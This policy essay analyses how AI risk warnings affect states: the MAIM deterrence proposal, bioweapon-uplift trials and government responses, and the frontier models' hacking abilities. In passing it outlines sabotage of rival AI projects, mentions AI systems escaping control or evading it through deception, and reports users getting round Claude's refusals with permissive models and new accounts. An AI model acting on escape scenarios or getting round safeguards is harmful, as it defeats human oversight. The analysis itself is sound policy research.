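If a state building superintelligence loses control of it, every country is in danger. If the state keeps control, it may soon have weapons that nobody else can match, an advantage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. Other states therefore have reason to fear for their survival before they know which will happen.

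*Superintelligence Strategy* warns most about an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. This could be the quickest way for one state to pull far ahead, and people would supervise the systems least at this stage. A state that feared either a rival's lead or a loss of control would therefore want to stop it.

In this argument, the two warnings give a state different reasons to act. A state that hears only that a rival may dominate the world can sabotage the rival or try to beat it, and will prefer to beat it if it expects to win. If it hears only that nobody can control superintelligence, it has a reason to stop every such project, including its own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and a colleague at his centre, adds that a recursion would alarm even the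 builder's allies, since they would share the consequences of a failure.

Together, the warnings apply even to a country whose officials think that only careless countries lose control of AI. If they are right about their own engineers, their rivals will still fear what they do with a system that obeys them, and the better they show that it will obey, the more their rivals will fear it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence even if its AI made that easy. Such a promise might prevent a war that starts from fear of domination, but it cannot reassure anybody who expects the system to escape. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that it would work even against the fear of domination, since Russia would take little comfort from American assurances.

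The threat of sabotage could also make loss-of-control warnings more effective. In Tan's race model, fear of a disaster does not restrain a state whose rival will deploy AGI if it waits. If each state could reliably stop the other's project, waiting would be safe, and fear would restrain them as it does a state with no rival. Tan argues that deterrence fails in an AGI race because the loser, unlike a nuclear power, cannot retaliate afterwards. MAIM relies on stopping the project before it succeeds, so this objection matters only to the extent that sabotage is unreliable.

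### Sabotage step by step, and the rest of the strategy

The sabotage would begin with espionage to find out what the rival is building and where. Insiders or hackers could then covertly tamper with training data or slow a training run, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If that failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's power supply or cooling. Missile or bomb attacks on data centres would be the last resort before wider hostilities.

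Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to do such things with or without a written doctrine. To make this less dangerous, they recommend that governments tell each other which activities would provoke which response, build large data centres away from cities, and avoid fortifying them in ways that a rival could take as preparation for a bid. Over time, governments would add inspections and ways to verify where AI chips are. The standoff would last until states could agree to build superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits. The proposal would thus delay superintelligence rather than ban it, and readers who share Aguirre's view that no one can ever control such a system will dislike its final stage.

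The strategy has two other parts, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation aims to deny terrorists dangerous AI capabilities by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and training models to refuse dangerous requests. Competitiveness concerns a state's strength relative to other states. It includes making drones and AI chips in the United States so that the country would depend less on Taiwan.

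Each part conflicts with the deterrent in some way. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out of AI projects but weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and sabotage them. No one has security like that, although terrorists' hackers are usually much less skilled than China's.

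Competitiveness raises a harder problem. Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile supply of AI chips among the targets a state could attack, so a country that makes its own chips deprives its rivals of one means of attack. But competition may also keep projects vulnerable for now, because a company in a hurry does not want to spend years and billions of dollars fortifying its buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on this when they say that defending against sabotage would slow a developer too much.

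Readers can also take the competitiveness part as a call to win. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's advocacy arm, urged policymakers to adopt the strategy "to ensure U.S. leadership". In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr summarises competitiveness as making sure that others do not get to superintelligence first. The drones and chip factories that the proposal recommends do not amount to that, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue at length against an American Manhattan Project, which they expect would typically lead to extreme escalation and at worst kill everyone. If a specialist who had studied the proposal could describe it as Mazarr did, a busy minister probably would too. Two months before the paper came out, Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win.

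### What the critics say, and how the proposal's defenders reply

Jason Ross Arnold objected, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that rivals may see too little of each other's work and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Part of the difficulty, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, is that AI systems cannot be counted like missiles and tests of what they can do are imprecise. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM, and that spies would find laboratory security remarkably lax. The first reply is only half convincing, because although states would misjudge each other anyway, a policy of striking on suspicion makes each misjudgement more dangerous.

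David Abecassis argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier thresholds for sabotage, with a wider margin. They add that a deterrent can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested where that limit lies.

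The comparison does not help them much, because a country notices when its power grid goes down. A recursion would happen inside a company, where AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this assisted work from fully autonomous research, but the change from one to the other would be long and gradual, with people doing a little less each month. A rival would have to guess when people no longer made a meaningful contribution.

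**Credibility.** Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely mostly on quieter methods, since AI projects are vulnerable to hackers, insiders and interruptions in the supply of chips. Those threats are easier to believe, but covert tampering works best when the victim mistakes it for a bug, and a developer that makes this mistake doesn't learn that continuing is risky. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, but this is true only if the victim knows it was sabotage.

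Iskander Rehman, one of the RAND critics, and his colleagues raised a different doubt about the incentive. If a state halts its project, it loses the project, which is about what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try. The reply is that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, and would show everyone its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That defends MAIM as a way to slow a race, and concedes that it might not stop one. (Hendrycks and Khoja still doubt that any state would press on against such a response.)

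**Escalation.** Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War powers from attacking each other. Under MAD, each side could survive a first strike and hit back, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, each side would keep threatening to strike first on the basis of ambiguous evidence, a situation he and his colleagues called a possible "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD in this way. They compare it to American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that superintelligence would provoke conflict even if nobody had proposed rules for it.

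But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both do. The strongest defence of the proposal is that if sabotage is coming anyway, it is better for both sides to know the steps. Whether sabotage is coming anyway depends on how strongly leaders believe that AI can give a decisive advantage, and the doctrine itself encourages that belief.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high both in a world of mutual sabotage threats and under an American national project. They rate the risk of losing control as medium in the first case and high in the second. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that fear of sabotage might have some value even to people who expect it to cause fights. Barnett and Scher rate both risks as low in the option they prefer, in which countries agree to build the means to halt AI development together.

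**Dispersed computing.** Today's most advanced models need many thousands of chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja say the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. But Barnett and Scher say the standoff might not last if a developer could spread the work over many ordinary-looking sites, or if better algorithms let it use far fewer chips. Hackers and insiders could still reach a dispersed project, because its sites would share code and a model. *Against racing to AGI*, which favours deterrence, warns that if projects also became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

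Several critics would instead make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Under his proposal, they would also disperse and protect their AI, stay roughly level with each other, and prepare society for accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also from RAND, want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient without slowing its progress. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) asks how the United States can deter hostile actions against its AI assets, and warns that officials must signal resolve without exposing vulnerability.

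These proposals would make a preventive war less tempting, but they would also protect a project that was about to lose control of its system, when other countries might most want to be able to stop it. Mazarr can accept that risk because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, with dangers that countries can prepare for one at a time. The risk would be unacceptable to someone who expects a system to escape suddenly.

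### Doubts that AGI would be decisive at all

MAIM depends heavily on the fear of domination, which some specialists think is overblown. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that nuclear powers would still be vulnerable to one another after AGI. To disarm a rival, a state would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at the first attempt, with no chance to test the plan in real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move launchers at random, keep its command systems off any network, or deliver bombs by other routes. Even a state made vastly richer by AGI could not safely invade a country that kept a few working warheads.

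Fearon worries more about AGI giving individuals and small groups access to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and about propaganda that tears societies apart. If he is right, the misuse warnings about terrorists deserve the most attention, and the remedies mostly involve denying terrorists access. Governments would then have less reason to race or to bomb anyone's data centre. The prize would still be large in money and conventional arms, so his argument weakens the prize reading without removing it. It does not affect the loss-of-control half of MAIM, because an escaped system could do enormous damage without defeating a nuclear power's deterrent.

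Other contributors to the same collection disagree about where the danger lies. Miles Brundage thinks that racing makes companies and states cut corners on safety, and expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, and suggests that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspections would be hard because civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so checking one would also expose a state's commercial and military secrets.

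Karl Mueller's contribution matters most for judging warnings because he separates what AGI can do from what leaders believe it can do, and argues that stability depends on the belief. A leader who thinks a rival is about to get a perfect first strike may attack even if Fearon is right that no such strike is possible.

### Advertising the weapon while arguing against it

The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* against a bid for dominance works only on readers who believe dominance is possible. The paper describes "superweapons", compares the winner with the Conquistadors, and identifies the intelligence recursion as the way to achieve dominance. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard, because it singles out the most potent of many possible paths. An official who doubts that his rivals could sabotage him might accept the paper's account of what dominance offers and ignore its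 warning.

Hendrycks and Khoja offer a reasonable answer while responding to a different objection, that governments would lack the foresight to act against a racing rival. They reply that many American security analysts already understand the stakes, that Chinese analysts are probably as alert, and that AI companies openly plan for a recursion. If so, the paper's most important readers learned little from it about what a state could gain by winning the race. They may have learned more about the danger of racing, because the idea that a rival would strike first was less familiar than the idea that the winner takes everything.

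*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applies them to AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, the study found that an attack is more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. The newsletter notes that informing leaders fully might therefore give them a reason to attack, while saying little leaves them unprepared. MAIM needs leaders to believe enough to hold back from their own bid, but the same belief would make them readier to attack someone else's. Loss-of-control warnings therefore carry an attention hazard too, because they give a state a reason to attack the people building the system, even though they give it no reason to want the system itself.

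Governments do not seem to have learned either lesson. Mazarr observes that neither Washington nor Beijing appears to think in MAIM's terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model. So far the proposal has influenced the debate among analysts, where even its opponents now begin by asking how to stop one country from attacking another's AI.

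## Bioweapon warnings and what governments did after them

Warnings that AI could help someone make a biological weapon have reached governments far more directly than MAIM has. On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply all the expertise that would-be attackers lack (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*).

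Anthropic had spent six months studying bioweapon risks from AI with biosecurity specialists. They found that the models of the time could fill in some steps that textbooks and Google do not cover, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from these findings to future models, and at the Senate hearing he called the danger "a grave threat to U.S. national security", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) describes Democrats and Republicans as equally worried.

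In his testimony, Amodei also warned about loss of control. He thought a powerful enough system might one day threaten humanity as a whole, but that it was hard to make policy about something so abstract and distant. He suggested dealing with nearer dangers first, as practice. The tests he wanted for bioweapons could also measure whether a system could escape control, so a senator concerned only about terrorists might still have voted for tests that helped with both dangers.

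He gave the senators a reason to compete, too. If the United States gave up AI, he said, adversaries would have it instead, and AI's growing ability in science could change the balance of power between nations. His first recommendation was to secure the supply of chips and models so that America kept its lead. But he also asked for safety tests that every new model would have to pass before release, and admitted that these might slow AI development substantially, which he said "may be a necessary outcome".

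### From forecast to product label

The early studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gave Amodei's forecast little support. OpenAI set 100 people written tasks about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 and the internet gave slightly more accurate answers than those with the internet alone, but the difference was small enough to be chance. In a RAND study from January 2024, teams playing attackers drew up plans with or without a chatbot, and the chatbot made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were. Both studies tested models that are now long out of date, and neither went beyond planning on paper.

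By 2025 the companies had begun to worry about the results of their own trials. Anthropic found that its models gave novices notable help in planning how to acquire a bioweapon. However, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that earlier trials of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Filters block a narrow class of answers about weapons, and more than 100 security measures protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic added these safeguards as a precaution, mainly against non-state attackers, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

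Two months later OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, "High" for biological and chemical danger. That rating is for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and that it too was being cautious. In August 2026 OpenAI was still treating its new models as "High".

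These measures concern amateurs, whose efforts no government would want to copy. But in March 2025 Anthropic had also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A government with a modest laboratory and bad intentions could conclude from that threshold that such a model would be useful to it.

### What the laboratory trials found

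Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to the period from mid-2025 to mid-2026. The best test of it so far took place at the start of that period. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for eight weeks, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and a randomly chosen half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

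Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and the group generally got further through the procedures before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

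So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%, which is a reason to be careful with any warning that rests on expert judgement alone.

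The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. In other ways it understated the danger. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work. The models have also improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. (An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, was one of the funders, but had no authority over the design.)

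Results were quite different for work done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems, some taking up to 13 hours, and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About nine in ten reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

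Chan and colleagues conclude that AI helps much more with digital work than with physical work, where a lack of hands-on skill still holds people back. They also cite an analysis that argues this barrier is overrated. Newer evidence does not settle the disagreement. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus, some with the company's new Beam model and others with an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 to measure how much its model adds to what people can already get elsewhere. As the available models improve, any one company achieves less by refusing.

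None of these trials measures what a state would gain. Chan and colleagues expect a state's specialists to benefit less than novices in relative terms, because specialists already know so much. But they add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for people with good laboratories and data. The familiar warning about amateurs barely covers this, which probably makes it less of an attention hazard for governments than it might have been.

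### What governments did

The bioweapon warning clearly influenced the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Chan and colleagues note that the order called for evaluations of whether AI could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also told agencies that fund biology to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

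It is harder to tell whether Amodei's testimony in particular had much influence. Four days before the hearing, seven companies had already promised the White House to test their models, and the head of RAND had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March. The order also responded to more than one warning. Its definition of a dangerous model covered help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. But no rule about deception was as concrete as the one about buying DNA.

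The order did little to acquire AI for weapons or spying, but it required a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden issued on 24 October 2024. The memorandum directed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the order, to test at least two leading models before their release, if the developers agreed. It also called for a plan for classified tests of whether AI could help with chemical and biological attacks. It directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt leading models faster and to remove obstacles to buying them. An accompanying framework banned some uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

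President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the duty to report. His administration was still concerned about biological weapons. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and presented the change as a relief for companies tired of regulation. The center kept the job of testing models with developers' consent, and Lutnick listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to look for, but not loss of control.

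Britain had made a similar change that February, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to study loss of control.

Both new names suggest that misuse warnings are better received than other warnings in a government that dislikes regulation. An official can call testing for bioweapons a matter of national security and avoid the word "safety", which had become politically awkward by 2025. But the institutes' work changed much less than their names, and neither institute acquired a model for its government to use against anyone.

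Britain made the clearest acquisition in October 2026, when it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to the announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credit for using their models, along with "trusted access" to some of their most capable models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab is part of a £165 million biosecurity programme.

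| Measure | Restricts | Tests | Acquires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | DNA purchases by federally funded researchers | Yes, with compulsory reports from developers | Hardly |
| US national security memorandum, October 2024 | Some of the government's own uses | Yes, if developers agree | Yes, for defence and intelligence |
| New name for the British institute, February 2025 | No | Yes | No |
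| New name for the American institute, June 2025 | No | Yes, if developers agree | No |
| British AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 | No | Not its main purpose | Yes, for medicine and biodefence |

The table separates testing from acquisition. After a test, a government knows more about what terrorists might do with the model, and perhaps about how useful it would be to the government's own scientists, but it normally cannot use the model for its own purposes.

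### Whether the warnings advertised the model

Al-Zawahiri wanted germs after learning that they were cheap and deadly. An official who hears that an AI model could teach an amateur to make them learns mostly about the model. Chan and colleagues cite a test of practical virology questions on which the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. That result appears in warnings, but it would work equally well in advertising. Fortune (2025) reported ChatGPT agent's "High" rating alongside its ability to book travel and prepare slides.

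If the warnings advertise the model, governments should have responded by seeking access to models for purposes other than making weapons, and some did. The British lab is the best evidence, because the government's announcement lists new biological risks from AI among the reasons for getting the models. It also lists faster drug discovery, which Britain might well have paid for anyway.

The American memorandum is much weaker evidence. Its case for faster adoption was mainly that rivals would otherwise gain a military and intelligence advantage. That reason would have applied even to a government that had never heard of AI-aided bioweapons.

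The companies that issue the warnings also sell the remedy. Amodei told the senators that AI's dangers and their solutions were often coupled, and that working at the frontier allowed Anthropic to see risks coming. The National (2026) reports accusations that AI companies are spreading panic to show off how powerful their models are. That motive is hard to rule out, but the companies have also spent money on filters that annoy some paying customers. A firm that only wanted attention could have issued warnings without adding filters.

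Other specialists' proposals, like Amodei's remedies against terrorists, do not require a state to lead in AI. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) advise the United States on preventing attacks, detecting them, tracing those responsible and recovering afterwards. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, wants governments to agree in advance on signs of danger that would trigger action. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that the core of a defence against AI-aided attacks is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

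Buying a model to design vaccines doesn't start an arms race, but a rival might doubt that vaccines are its only purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention allows defensive research, and much of what scientists learn from such research would also be useful for attack. Soviet officials had similar doubts about the Americans after 1969. Britain's defence laboratory is a partner in the new biosecurity programme, so other governments may have doubts about the programme too, although the plans published so far concern disease detection and medicine.

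### Whether any state has sought AI-aided bioweapons

The closest thing to public evidence that states have used AI to pursue biological weapons is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's models for biological research that could support weapons development. In one, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, a grant application proposed making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic found links to a military research institute. Another case involved a state-associated laboratory for infectious diseases.

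CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic could not assert that the scientists intended harm or show that anyone would use the research for a weapon. Such research can also serve vaccine development. The title of Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* goes further than the company did. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in one 30-day period and was equally unsure of the intentions behind them.

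Nothing in the published accounts of these cases suggests that a warning prompted the research. Scientists did such experiments long before chatbots existed, and the scientists in these cases may have used Claude for the same reasons as everyone else. The US State Department has assessed for years that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. If either country now uses AI in its programme, a warning could at most explain why it chose that tool.

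There is no public evidence that these warnings have led a state to seek AI-aided bioweapons. That is only mildly reassuring, because a state that did so would be breaking a treaty and would hide it. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet bioweapons programme only after people who had worked in it defected.

The cases show how well denying access to a model works against a determined user. In the grant case, the applicant reached Claude through an intermediary service that got around regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the applicant sent it to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities. In another case, a scientist working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but filters kept the work on weaker models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave only limited help.

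### Whether safety language eased military adoption

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue more broadly that companies and AI safety organisations have used talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk to speed up the military's adoption of AI, compromising ordinary safety standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry.

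Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, argued that experts should estimate a technology's risks and the public, through its institutions, should decide how much risk to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. No comparable limit exists for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies use their own judgement instead. They also say companies have borrowed engineers' terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and made them meaningless. A general may then assume that a model that has passed these tests is reliable enough to use in war.

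According to this criticism, fear of extinction and fear of China are both to blame, so it applies to both kinds of warning. If it is right, a speaker who warns about loss of control instead of misuse can still help the military buy AI.

Part of the criticism is convincing. A test of whether a chatbot helps a novice grow a virus does not measure whether it will identify a target correctly, and an agency that treated the test as evidence of correct targeting would be making a dangerous mistake. The institutes' new names make this confusion easier, because "security" can mean both protecting the public from AI and using AI to protect the state. Khlaaf and Myers West add that unreliable systems would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit, so lowering standards could harm the lead over China that supporters of fast adoption want.

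Amodei's 2023 testimony is the closest thing to a reply from the side the critics target. He asked Congress to make safety tests compulsory and to bar models that failed them, even if that slowed the industry. Someone trying to make military contracts easier to get had no obvious reason to ask for that. But he also wanted America to keep its lead, and the government acted on that advice more readily than on his call for compulsory tests.

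The critics also struggle to show that safety language caused military adoption. Armies were buying AI before anyone warned about chatbots and bioweapons, and they had the usual reasons to want more of it once the models improved. Better evidence would be an official who accepted lower standards because of a safety argument, but Khlaaf and Myers West rely mainly on how companies and safety organisations argue.

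## Cyberattack warnings and government demand for the models

An AI system that can break into computers is far more useful to a government than one that can help an amateur grow a virus. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each warned that a new model was dangerously good at hacking, and press reports soon described intelligence agencies using Anthropic's model. But governments had already been testing and buying AI for years before either warning.

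### What hacking ability offers a state

A government can aim a cyberattack much better than a germ. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached about 100,000 computers by 2010 but sabotaged only centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, because its designers had written it to ignore other equipment. Aim can also fail, as it did in 2017 when Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a program called NotPetya. It spread worldwide and did damage that American officials put at about $10 billion, some of it to Russian companies. The damage was still less than a pandemic could cause, and Russia continued its cyberattacks.

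Unlike germ weapons, hacking tools are also useful in peacetime and legal to own. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure in peacetime, but the norm covers only how states use such tools.

Government agencies that would want such models also already exist. The United States set up a military Cyber Command in 2009, and its National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is much older. These agencies always need new ways to break into computer systems, because many break-ins rely on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and the flaw loses most of its value once the maker fixes it. A model that finds flaws quickly meets a need these agencies had long before anyone warned about AI.

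Finding a flaw in a program is much of the work of repairing it, so the same discovery can serve defence or attack. A scientist who makes a virus more dangerous still has to invent a vaccine. The NSA once found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it for years as a way into other people's computers, instead of telling Microsoft, which could have repaired it. Someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. North Korean hackers then used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russian hackers used it in the NotPetya attack.

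A state would gain less from hacking ability than from obedient superintelligence. Hardly anyone expects hacking ability to let one state rule the others, so a government that wants it can contract for access to a model instead of racing to build its own.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public. Anthropic said that the software industry needed time to prepare, because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Project Glasswing was Anthropic's scheme to give selected organisations early access so that they could fix such flaws.

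Anthropic warned of misuse and launched a product in the same announcement. It also said that the model could enable non-experts to create sophisticated attacks, an ability that is alarming in the hands of criminals but would be attractive to Cyber Command for its junior officers. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* notes that some people were sceptical of a company describing its own model as too dangerous to release.

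Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Testers gave the model access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. A complete takeover needed 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

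The simulated company had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial site.

A newer version finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial site in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could be chance, but finishing the industrial site, which no model had done before, is harder to attribute to chance. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute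 estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace too.

OpenAI gave its strongest warning on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model is at that level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI assigned the rating itself and, like Anthropic, had a new product to sell.

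The cyberattack warnings gave officials much firmer evidence than the early bioweapons warnings did. Amodei's 2023 testimony was a forecast, and the best laboratory trial since then found no clear benefit to novices. But a British government body watched Mythos Preview complete a simulated attack. Its report resembles the MAUD Committee's 1941 findings more than Einstein's letter, because it gave governments evidence that the technology worked.

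### What governments were already doing

Several programmes that might look like responses to Mythos Preview began earlier. The AI Security Institute has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. In the United States, what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

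CAISI signed agreements with three more companies on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as building on earlier agreements and says that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, although the timing suggests a reaction to Mythos Preview. Developers often hand over models with the safeguards weakened or removed, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings. Testing without safeguards measures the danger properly, but it also shows officials the version of the model that would be most useful for attack.

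The American military also wanted Anthropic's models before the public had heard of Mythos Preview. The Pentagon demanded Claude for "all legal purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and has been trying since February to block it as a supplier. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* recounts that the Pentagon had nevertheless reportedly used Claude before and during the war with Iran. The dispute was over how freely the Pentagon could use Claude, so it did not need a warning to make it want the model.

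### Intelligence agencies and the new model

The NSA was reportedly among the first 40 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview. If so, it probably got the model at about the same time as the warning became public, so the public warning is very unlikely to have prompted its interest. Anthropic may have briefed officials beforehand, but it is not publicly known whether the NSA asked for access or Anthropic offered it.

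On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to discuss the government's use of the model, according to Business Today's *Despite blacklist, NSA is reportedly using Anthropic’s Mythos*. The meeting came after the warning and is the clearest early sign of interest beyond the agencies already using AI.

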